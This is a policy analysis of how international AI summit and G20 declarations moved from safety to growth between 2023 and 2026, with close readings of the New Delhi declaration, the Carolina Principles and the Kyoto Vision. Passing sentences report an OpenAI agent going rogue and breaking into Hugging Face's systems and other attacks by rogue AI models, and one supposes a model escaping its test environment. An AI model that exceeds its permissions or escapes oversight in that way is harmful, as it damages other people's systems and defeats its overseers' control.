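Some suspected that Britain was just following Washington. The prime minister's spokesman denied it, saying "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. A British government source also objected to specific wording that Britain could not get changed, PYMNTS reported. Britain's reasons are consistent with its policy at Bletchley and with the stronger focus on security it announced a few days later, but less consistent with its later conduct in New Delhi.

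### The objection that Paris neglected severe risk

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme dangers from technology, asked countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to CSIS, the critics argued that frontier models had become far more capable since Bletchley, which made the risks greater and safeguards more urgent.

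Macron came closest to an answer in his closing speech. Hallam reports that he favoured cutting red tape but said regulation was needed because people would otherwise reject AI as unreliable: "We need a trustworthy AI." The OECD's ministers had made the same argument in 2019. It is a good argument for consumer protection, but it does not answer the critics. A model could help a terrorist make a pathogen and still seem reliable to its millions of other users, so public trust is a poor guide to whether anyone has dealt with that danger.

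A better defence of the organisers is that work on severe risk continued around the summit. A week earlier, more than a hundred contributors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the first International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the Bletchley summit had commissioned. Several side events dealt with loss of control. But the leaders did little with this work. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul had published them by then, CSIS notes, but none presented its framework at the event, and several used the stage to launch products.

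### New names for the safety institutes

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December, the international network to which both belong also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

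The British name change is weak evidence that governments had lost interest in danger, although commentators often cite the new names as proof. The British government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That narrowed its work towards the severe risks that the critics in Paris wanted leaders to discuss. The American change fits the commentators' interpretation better, because the administration also asked the centre to help protect US companies from burdensome foreign regulation. But the centre kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

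China, by contrast, announced an organization around the time of the Paris summit in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, although CSIS notes that it works differently from the British and American institutes.

### The G7 at Kananaskis

The G7 (2025) leaders made a similar turn at Kananaskis, Canada, on 17 June. Their Statement on AI for Prosperity is mainly about getting people and organisations to use AI. They also promised to "power AI now and into the future", referring to electricity supply. In the opening paragraph, they referred to the dangers only as "negative externalities", an economics term for harm to third parties.

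Some of their promises were unusually practical. Canada would host "rapid solution labs" on what keeps governments from adopting AI, according to The Canadian Press' *G7 members agree to increase use of artificial intelligence in public sector* (2025). The members would also draw up a road map for successful projects and a shared catalogue of AI tools. The G7's industry and technology ministers later reported that the labs had taken place and that work on the catalogue was continuing. These promises required few resources and concerned matters that governments control, which helps explain why the G7 could act on them within months.

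The G7 Research Group, which counts the promises made at each summit, found 47 on AI at Kananaskis, more than a third of the summit's total. At Charlevoix in 2018, leaders made 24 promises on AI, 21 of which dealt with risks. Trump was president at the time of both summits. He disowned Charlevoix's main communiqué within hours, though this was because of a trade dispute. The risks were also different in 2018, when a third of the promises concerned gender equality. Even so, the comparison shows that a Trump administration can accept AI texts about risk, so his presence alone cannot explain the change.

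### The New Delhi declaration

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. About 300,000 people came. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by Brookings Institution researchers who attended, describes it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras". Each theme includes at least one voluntary initiative, and the table shows the verb the endorsers use for each initiative.

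| Theme | Initiative | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic resources | Take note |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI | Take note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognise |
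| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience | Take note |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development | Take note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | Recognise the principles, take note of the playbook |

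The declaration uses the phrase "take note of" for most of the initiatives, so a government could endorse it without joining any of them. The G20 used the same phrase in 2019 for policy advice it was unwilling to support. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

Only two sentences in the declaration come close to committing its endorsers to action. In the preamble they "will work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", and at the end they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". The second is a very weak promise because it only commits them to advancing aspirations. The declaration includes no sum of money, deadline or compliance check, and it gives no one a specific task.

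On safety, the endorsers said that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" was the foundation of public trust and economic benefit. They recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation" while serving the public interest. They also thought it important to understand "potential security aspects" better. The text contains nothing else on safety, and the words "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in it.

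The companies' promises had also become milder. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) covers the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which developers made alongside the declaration. They promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve how they test models in more languages and cultural settings. Both are useful, particularly in India, which has 22 official languages. But companies made no promise in New Delhi comparable to the one they had made at Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold.

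As in Paris, specialists still discussed safety outside the leaders' text. Bengio presented a second International AI Safety Report, and the OECD was preparing a new version of its reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima code. Brookings reports that panels struggled with the problem of new models outgrowing the tests meant to measure them.

### Who endorsed it, and why the refusers could

The list of endorsers kept growing after the summit, so news reports give different totals. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported the first official count of 86 countries and two international organisations. Three days later Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for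 Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

Few people expected the United States to endorse the declaration. In New Delhi the US delegation's leader, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and Common Dreams concluded that the United States would stay out again. But the declaration did not require the United States to accept any global governance. It does not contain the word "governance", creates no body with authority over anyone, and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty.

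The words "inclusive", "diversity", "gender" and "sustainable", which had reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris, were also missing from the New Delhi text. The Paris signatories had worried about the planet, while the New Delhi endorsers wanted AI to be energy efficient, which companies also want because it lowers their electricity bills.

It is hard to prove that the Indian drafters chose this wording to suit Washington, but they clearly wanted many signatories. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters on the eve of publication that "we are just trying to maximize the number". He could focus on the number because the wording was already settled. A revised draft dated 10 February, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text.

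Brookings suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation, but it is weak evidence because the United States gave up nothing by endorsing.

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris statement because the text was unclear on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The same government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which leaves out both subjects. Perhaps ministers had expected little from an Indian text about development, or did not want to be left out once the United States had joined. Either way, Britain did not hold the New Delhi declaration to the standard it had cited in refusing the Paris statement.

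### Weighing the explanations

The change of US government explains less of this shift than it seems to. The Seoul summit's hosts had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in May 2024, and France had chosen its summit's name and themes before the American election that November. The Trump administration refused to sign the French text, so it is very unlikely to have determined what the text said. Its influence is easier to see in what the New Delhi declaration left out. Without Trump, that declaration would probably still have been about development, but with more on governance and the environment, and perhaps a paragraph on risk.

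Competition with China shaped what American and European leaders said. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model for free, and the share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%. Vance's warning about authoritarian suppliers came a few weeks later. Von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs", and Macron presented Europe as a third way between the United States and China. A government that believes it is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that might slow it down. But the rivalry was already intense in 2023, when the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, and DeepSeek's release came too late to set the French agenda.

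The hosts' interests fit the timing much better, and investment was a large part of those interests. A host chooses the summit's title, its guests and the first draft of its declaration. Britain had wanted to lead on AI safety, while France wanted investors and had nuclear power to offer them. "Here we just 'plug baby, plug!'", Macron told them. India wanted to show off its own AI industry, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a "$200 billion boost". A great deal of money was at stake by then. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Some of the investments might have happened without a summit, but they gave each host a success to announce, which would have been awkward alongside a declaration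 about catastrophe.

Developing countries' demand for access explains much of the rest of the turn. Most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration have no company building frontier AI. They cannot test such models before release or set limits for the developers, but they can lose out if the technology is too expensive or works badly in their languages. Brookings attributes the turn partly to this fear of exclusion. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told NBC News that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea that AI is a race between the United States and China (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). With so many more countries invited, access was bound to take up more of the agenda.

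The United States saw the same demand as a market. Kratsios told the delegates that developing countries lacked finance and technical skills, and offered both through several US lending and aid agencies and a new corps of technical volunteers. The help was for countries importing American chips, models and data centres. He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches large companies and shuts poor countries out. The costs of complying with regulation can have that effect. But testing a handful of frontier models before release would cost very little for a country that only uses them, and an accident with one of them could harm that country as much as any other. The demand for access therefore explains why development was added to the texts, but not why safety had to be dropped.

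Kratsios welcomed the progression from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but thought it might be little more than "cosmetic", since too many international meetings still had an atmosphere of fear. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for an end to the summits, given the lack of tangible results. But the series is continuing, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

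## What did the G20 agree on AI at Chapel Hill?

The United States held the rotating presidency of the G20 in 2026 and gathered technology and trade ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September for what it called the Innovation Ministerial. The hosts were Michael Kratsios, who six months earlier in New Delhi had rejected any global governance of AI, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The ministers agreed on three texts: a Ministerial Statement in six parts, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, and the G20 AI Prosperity Objectives, which are about skills.

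Press reports said that the G20 had backed light regulation, which is a fair, if loose, summary of the Carolina Principles. They were wrong to say that it had also called on governments not to create new bodies to govern AI. The United States asked for such a promise, but none of the three texts contains it.

### What Washington asked for

Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press the other members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, according to a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, thought the request effective because it was about procedure. Washington wanted other governments to do without the bodies that write rules, and it proposed no rules of its own for them to criticise.

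On the first day, Kratsios told delegates that governments need not treat each new invention as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem", Geo News reported. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, added by video that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

The request suited American business. Reuters noted that nearly all of the largest AI companies are American, and that they want less regulation abroad or a say in how it is written. Competition with China mattered too. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Reuters that the growing strength of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had made the administration more eager to keep other countries within "the American tech ecosystem".

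The United States was asking other countries to forgo a kind of institution that it might yet create itself. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The White House had also finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release, but had not published it. Curi wrote that Kratsios's office and Lutnick's department were competing for control of AI policy, a claim that a White House spokesperson dismissed as "fake news".

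Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety". It got public trust into the texts, but not safety in any meaningful sense.

### What the ministers agreed to do

The table sets out the main promises by subject. "Statement" is the Ministerial Statement, "Principles" the Carolina Principles and "Objectives" the AI Prosperity Objectives.

| Subject | Main promises | Verbs | Text |
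|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Fund basic research, simplify grants, share results from discontinued projects | aim to | Principles |
| Finance | Combine public, private and venture capital; pay for results | aim to | Principles |
| Regulation | Use existing rules for each sector; direct new rules at gaps | aim to | Principles |
| AI in public services | Try out promising uses and measure the results | aim to | Statement |
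| AI in public services | Buy, adapt and deploy AI applications | will pursue practical measures to | Statement |
| Skills | See that people acquire the skills an AI job market needs | will ensure | Statement |
| Skills | Expand credentials, apprenticeships and AI teaching | will seek to | Objectives |
| Intellectual property | Protect creators while leaving room for AI development | recognize | Statement |
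| Standards | Promote access to secure and trustworthy models; advance the science of measuring AI | encourage | Statement |
| Supply chains | Share production data, diversify suppliers, address trade barriers | seek to | Statement |

The research and finance promises cover a technology's development from the laboratory to the market, and some are more inventive than the usual call for more money. In the Principles, the G20 ministers aim to preserve and share intermediate results from discontinued projects so that other researchers don't have to repeat the same failures. They also aim to use "results-based funding", in which a government pays for a breakthrough once it is achieved rather than for the attempt, but neither idea has a budget.

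In the G20 Statement, the ministers set out sensible steps for using AI in public services. A government identifies valuable uses, runs pilots, develops a measure of success for each, and uses the results to decide "whether and how" to invest more, so a pilot that fails need not get more money. The ministers intend governments to evaluate benefits, such as faster service, and not what a model might do if someone misused it.

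The ministers used their strongest wording on skills, saying they "will ensure that our peoples develop the in-demand skills" needed for the job market. No minister can guarantee that, and nobody could check it because they gave no number or date. The nine points of the G20 Objectives are more practical, and include doctoral programmes funded by industry, training that employers pay for, and courses that may come with a promise of a job. The ministers expect AI to have "implications for the workforce" and want to prepare people for "transitions", but they did not mention unemployment or income support for workers displaced by AI.

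The Statement introduces a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact, which companies, universities and research institutes can join to support the Objectives.

The ministers promised least on intellectual property. That part of the Statement uses "recognize" eight times and has one operative clause, which encourages members to help build up countries' capacity to run intellectual property systems. According to *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Lutnick argued at the meeting that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted works under "fair use", an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The ministers did not endorse his view. They mentioned both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright, and left each country to settle the matter through its own legal processes. They also recognised the importance of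 "fair and appropriate remuneration".

The part on standards deals mainly with trade. The ministers hope that AI can compare countries' technical rules and so spare manufacturers from testing the same product twice. They came closest to the work of the AI safety institutes when they encouraged "measurement science for AI", a phrase that resembles the new name of the institutes' international network.

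On supply chains, the ministers seek to share "non-sensitive data on global production capacity" so that governments can spot shortages early. They also want to address "unnecessary" barriers to market access, including "overly burdensome" permits, forced transfers of technology and "unnecessary data localization mandates" (laws requiring companies to store data inside a country). Qualifiers such as "unnecessary" let any government say that its own barriers are necessary.

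### The clauses on regulation

In the third part of the Principles, the ministers aim to apply "existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks to emerging technologies, where appropriate". Under this approach, a medicines agency would judge an AI tool that reads scans, and a bank supervisor would judge one that approves loans. They argue that such agencies already have expertise, enforcement powers and a "contextual understanding of risks". This is a good argument for most uses of AI, because a new AI regulator would have to learn medicine and banking from scratch.

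In the next point, the ministers aim to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and to write rules that fill gaps instead of duplicating existing protections. The word "adequately" means a government may regulate even where a law already applies, if that law does the job badly. The Ministerial Statement's summary of this point omits the word, so the summary is slightly stricter.

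Three other points give governments room to regulate. Regulators have flexibility to find another approach where existing law does not "fit neatly". Governments should update rules that no longer suit the technology, and the ministers did not say that updates must loosen them. The ministers also aim to use data from supervised trials to revise regulations or write new ones. Two points favor moving faster. One is the clause about the drawbacks of delaying a technology, and the other is a promise to consider faster approval for pilot projects because, they say, supervised trials carry less risk.

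At the closing press conference, Kratsios gave commercial drones as an example of a technology that needed new rules, because aviation law was not written for large-scale drone delivery, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Frontier AI fits his exception at least as well. A general-purpose model belongs to no sector until somebody uses it in one, so a medicines agency or bank supervisor has no reason to examine it before release. If the model can help someone build a weapon, or can escape its developer's test environment, the danger exists before any sector regulator is involved. A government that wanted to require safety tests for such models could cite the Carolina Principles in support.

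### How the descriptions compare with the text

The most widely repeated error is about new regulators. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, said the Principles call on governments to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". Neither the Principles nor the other two texts contain such a call. The reporters probably mistook Washington's aim, announced the day before, for the outcome. The same claim appeared in the Global Times commentary nine days later.

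Other accounts overstate the ministers' position less severely. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* says the ministers called on countries to refrain from regulations that would hinder innovation, but the ministers wrote that "outdated or inflexible" approaches "can unintentionally restrict innovation", which almost any regulator would accept. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that members favoured existing rules "rather than creating new requirements" and mentioned the clause on gaps only further down.

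Even Kratsios's own summary was a little stronger than the agreed text. On the first day he said that countries which signed on would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". In the text the ministers agreed the next day, they aim to "focus" new regulation on such considerations, which makes these a priority without ruling out new regulation for other purposes. Kratsios may have been paraphrasing, or another government may have got the verb changed overnight.

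The official American announcement was more cautiously worded than the press coverage. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists research, commercialisation and "trusted technology adoption" as the subjects of the Principles, and quotes Kratsios on "flexible policy frameworks". The phrase "light-touch", which both supporters and critics have used, does not appear in the three texts either, but it does describe their general direction. The ministers showed considerable concern about premature or excessive regulation and hardly any about regulation coming too late.

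### Security, trust and risk

New Delhi's declaration contained neither "safety" nor "risk". The ministers at Chapel Hill used cautionary words surprisingly often, even though their host was more openly hostile to regulation than New Delhi's. This table counts every use of the relevant words, except in two places where the ministers speak of "securing a prosperous future".

| Words | Statement | Principles | Objectives |
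|---|---|---|---|
| secure, securely, security | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| trust, trustworthy | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| reliable | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| risk, risks, risk-based | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ministers used most of these words as adjectives to describe things they wanted more of. They promised to spread "secure and trustworthy" AI, adoption, applications and infrastructure, but did not say what makes a model secure or who decides. The word "safety" appears once, in the passage on trade, where it refers to data that AI could help compare between countries' product standards.

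The word "risk" is not much more informative. Two of its nine uses concern supply chains, and two are in the phrase "risk-based approaches". Four more concern supervised trials, the expertise of regulators, and the balance between risk and opportunity. In the remaining use, the ministers hoped that good policy would deliver the benefits of technology "while protecting our peoples from risks", but they did not name those risks. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

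The G20 ministers at Chapel Hill agreed three texts on technology without a specific warning about AI, which is striking given what had happened that summer. An OpenAI agent, a program that acts with little human supervision, had gone rogue and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Reuters reported. In the same week as the Chapel Hill meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, told a different group, the G20 finance ministers, that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan.

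The ministers recognised that "market competition alongside standards" could help make AI trustworthy, and affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Competition works well for qualities that customers notice, such as accuracy or speed, but badly when the harm falls on somebody else. For example, a customer may want a model that is good at breaking into other people's computers.

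### How the ministers reached consensus

Lutnick called the agreement "an enormous amount of work" and told reporters that governments sometimes stay outside a consensus "to make a point". This time, he said, they had kept to the subject, and "all 20 countries" had agreed. However, the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and in December 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said that Washington would not invite South Africa to G20 meetings while the US held the presidency. That probably explains why the texts are written on behalf of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill" rather than the G20.

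In both the Statement and the Principles, the ministers call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". This sentence did the most to make agreement possible. The United States could read it as a rejection of global governance, but it also protects the national laws that Washington dislikes, and any government that wants a new AI regulator can cite its own sovereignty. Kratsios was right that the Principles could work "within any legal system", but that is also why they require so little.

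#### China and Russia

Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, represented China in the trade sessions. He asked for open-source AI, an open and non-discriminatory system of standards, and a leading role for the United Nations in setting them, according to *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经. He also quoted Xi's call for a broadly supported global framework for AI governance.

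China got some of this. The ministers said that standards can promote growth when they support "open, fair, non-discriminatory, and transparent" competition, which is close to Jiang's wording. They left out the UN and open-source AI, but China could accept that because the texts do not stop it from pursuing either elsewhere. The passage on forced technology transfer repeats an old American and European complaint about China. China's own foreign investment law has prohibited the practice since 2020, so its officials could agree to the passage without admitting anything.

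The texts do not mention American export controls, so they did not require China to accept the controls or the United States to relax them. After meeting the Chinese delegation at Chapel Hill, Lutnick indicated that he saw no reason to ease the restrictions on advanced chips, The Star reported.

Russia probably had similar reasons. Its government has long insisted on national control over the internet, so the sentence on sovereignty would have suited it. The ministers also kept Ukraine and sanctions out of the texts.

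#### The European Union

The Principles accommodate the EU's AI Act, even though it is the best-known example of the kind of broad AI law that Washington opposes. The Act has been in force since 2024, so it is one of the "existing legal frameworks" on which the Principles tell governments to rely. The texts also contain phrases that sound European, such as "human-centric" and "fundamental freedoms", and refer repeatedly to privacy and data protection.

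Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, played down the disagreement. "The differences are not so big when we look at it in practice," she told Axios (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). In her view, Europe regulates in advance, while the United States reaches similar results through court cases and hundreds of state laws. She made the same argument on the second day, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026).

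She had a point, at least about familiar harms. In August, Meta had settled with 51 American attorneys general and agreed to limit how long teenagers use Instagram and Facebook. But courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to deal with an accident large enough to be irreversible, the subject of most safety pledges since Bletchley. Virkkunen seems to know this. After the meeting, she told Bloomberg that recent attacks by rogue AI models showed that governments needed to prepare together, and added, "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries".

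Judging by its actions, which are better evidence than its diplomacy, the Commission did not think it had promised to avoid new institutions. On 31 August it brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The next day, as the ministers gathered, it sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. A month later, Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and the EU backed a Finnish and Norwegian proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety.

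Washington had some leverage of its own. It had used tariffs to press the EU to relax its digital laws, and in June it had temporarily cut off access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models for foreigners, including its European allies. European ministers may have wanted to avoid another quarrel over a text that required nothing of them.

### The companies at the meeting

The guest list was unusual for a meeting of governments. Kratsios spoke by video on the first day with Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Lutnick's guests on the second day were Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Tom Brown of Anthropic and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. Lutnick told Axios that he wanted people who would "get on the plane".

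Musk complained that European policy "inhibits progress". He also urged countries to build new energy sources for data centres. According to one of Curi's sources, American officials had hoped to avoid that subject because data centres had become an issue in the November congressional elections and Chinese officials were in the audience.

Huang made the most substantial argument. He told reporters that because AI is still in its "formative stages", governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone, while companies take responsibility for safety. His argument has some merit, because officials are bad at predicting how people will use a new technology, and a law against an imagined problem may hinder useful products for years. But a severe danger is hypothetical until the first time it happens, and AI agents had already carried out attacks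 by September 2026.

The ministers did not adopt Huang's distinction. They allowed for new rules on "novel considerations", even where nobody has been harmed yet. It is hard to tell how far the companies influenced the texts, since governments normally settle most of the wording before ministers arrive. Industry still has a prominent place in them. Governments aim to consult companies on research priorities, use voluntary, industry-led standards, and design training with employers, while the texts place no obligation on AI developers in return.

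### Criticism in the Chinese press

The Global Times commentary, by an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, appeared on 11 September, nine days after China had joined the consensus. It argued that the Principles serve American interests by lowering costs for technology companies at home and opening markets for them abroad. It also linked the Principles to an earlier White House order on exporting the American "AI technology stack", a package of chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications, and argued that they supply the rules to go with that package.

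The commentary also accused Washington of inconsistency for wanting fewer barriers to AI abroad while restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. It warned that developing countries might find American AI easy to adopt at first but come to depend on it later, since using a foreign model does not give a country its own compute, engineers or industry.

The account of American motives is persuasive, and administration officials make little effort to hide them. The charge of inconsistency is also fair. But the commentary is wrong that the Principles demand lower regulatory barriers to deploying AI across borders. The closest passage, on market access in the Ministerial Statement, concerns supply chains. All three texts also mention strengthening "domestic technological capabilities", which partly answers the worry about dependence. The phrase does not itself provide any data centres, but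 it suggests that poorer members, or China, had raised the same concern in the negotiations.

A commentary by one academic, even in a state newspaper, is not the Chinese government's position. Beijing most likely saw no contradiction. The text it accepted was not binding, and it remained free to let its press attack the country that wrote the first draft.

### The leaders' summit in Miami

The G20's leaders are due to consider the Principles for formal adoption on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. Adoption would give them more political weight but no legal force. Stan argues that such language matters anyway, because national governments cite it when they act at home. Ministries could quote the Carolina Principles either to oppose a new AI regulator or to support one.

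Expectations for the summit have been modest since at least July, when Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported sources' view that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the event mainly as a setting for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

Ten days before the summit, G20 members still disagreed over parts of the leaders' declaration, particularly on trade, according to Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's envoy to the G20. He said the draft was at an advanced stage (Вести.ru, *Посол Бердыев заявил о разногласиях по итоговой декларации саммита G20*, 4 December). Berdyev was speaking to the newspaper Izvestia, where Базанов and Костина (2026) wrote in *Заключить контакт* that Washington wanted the declaration to update world trade rules and in effect legitimise Trump's tariffs, and that other members objected. Both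 outlets are close to the Russian government, which likes to present itself as a mediator, but a dispute over tariffs is plausible.

Berdyev did not mention a dispute about AI, but the leaders may still argue over what to call it. The ministers used "artificial intelligence" throughout, three weeks before Trump announced at the United Nations that he wanted a new name for it. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume of essays published for the summit, already lists "supporting super intelligence" under one of the summit's three themes. China has so far accepted only that Americans may use the term.

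Because the declaration needs consensus, the dispute over trade could also hold up whatever it contains on AI. If members can't agree, the host can publish a summary in its own name that notes who disagreed with what, as happened repeatedly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Carolina Principles would then remain a text agreed by ministers, as they have been since September.

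## What does the Kyoto Vision promise on "super intelligence" in science?

The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science is a one-page political declaration that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed on 4 October 2026. Their science ministers promised to try new ways of funding research, widen scientists' access to AI, and support young researchers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched the declaration in Kyoto at the annual Science and Technology in Society forum, a meeting of scientists, officials and business leaders.

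The ministers wrote "super intelligence" five days after Trump ordered US agencies to adopt the term. They never used the words "artificial intelligence", as Constantin (2026) points out in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*. These governments went further than China, which had only agreed to respect the American choice of words. They endorsed a text that uses the term, though they may not use it at home.

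### Who endorsed it

IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists the endorsers besides the United States:

- in Europe: Britain, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy and Poland
- in Asia and the Pacific: Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates
- in Latin America: Argentina and Chile

China and India, which along with the United States publish the most scientific papers, are absent. So are France, Canada, Australia, Brazil and the EU as a body, though six EU members endorsed the text. Some absent countries may not have refused to join, and the list may grow, as New Delhi's did. After the head of Norway's research council led a delegation to the forum, the Norwegian education ministry said the government had not considered whether to join. The White House science office had told Norway that it still could, according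 to Rønning (2026), in *Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ*, an article in the Norwegian research magazine Forskerforum.

### Funding and talent

IANS reports that the ministers backed a wider mix of research funding, including long awards, rapid grants, prizes and challenges. A long award lets a scientist take on a problem that may yield nothing for years, while a rapid grant is more useful in an epidemic, when a normal application would take too long. The ministers also encouraged experiments with new kinds of research institution, which would give scientists differing amounts of money, freedom and direction. They welcomed "metascience", the empirical study of how people conduct, organise and fund science.

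The funding part of the Vision mostly described what some endorsers were already doing. Germany set up SPRIND, an agency for radical innovation, in 2019, and Britain set up ARIA, an agency for high-risk research, in 2023. The US National Science Foundation had announced an office of metascience before the Kyoto meeting, according to EcoPortal's *EE. UU. y otros 16 países respaldan la Visión de Kioto* (2026).

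EcoPortal also reports a promise to uphold integrity, reproducibility and transparency in research, and to recognise negative and null results, which contradict a hypothesis or show no effect. Scientists often leave such results unpublished, so an AI model trained on published papers learns too little about what doesn't work. The G20 ministers made a similar proposal at Chapel Hill, to share results from discontinued projects.

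The ministers committed to finding and investing in able students and early-career researchers, and giving them more freedom to pursue ambitious work. They called for practical training, fellowships, research partnerships and doctoral programmes that span sectors. They were especially concerned about a shortage of people who can run and improve complicated scientific instruments.

The ministers did not say how much they would invest in young researchers, so their statement commits governments to little. EcoPortal notes that the Trump administration wants to halve the funding of the National Science Foundation, which supports many doctoral students and young scientists. Congress would have to agree, and it largely rejected a similar cut for 2026. But even if the cut went through, the United States could say that it was still investing in young researchers.

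### The clauses on super intelligence

*17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* (Daws, 2026) calls the Vision a government AI research agenda, although only one of the Vision's three parts is mainly about AI. In that part, the ministers recognised that super intelligence already speeds up research and allows new kinds of inquiry. The table shows what else they said, as IANS and EcoPortal report it, and who would have to act.

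| Subject | What the ministers said | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for researchers | They will expand access | Ministries can buy licences, but companies control the best models |
| Scientific data | They will expand access | Ministries and the institutions that hold the data |
| Compute | They will expand access | Ministries with a budget for it |
| Experimental facilities | They will expand access | Ministries and the laboratories they fund |
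| AI in everyday scientific work | They encourage it | Researchers and their employers |
| Autonomous experiments | They see an opportunity | Nobody in particular |

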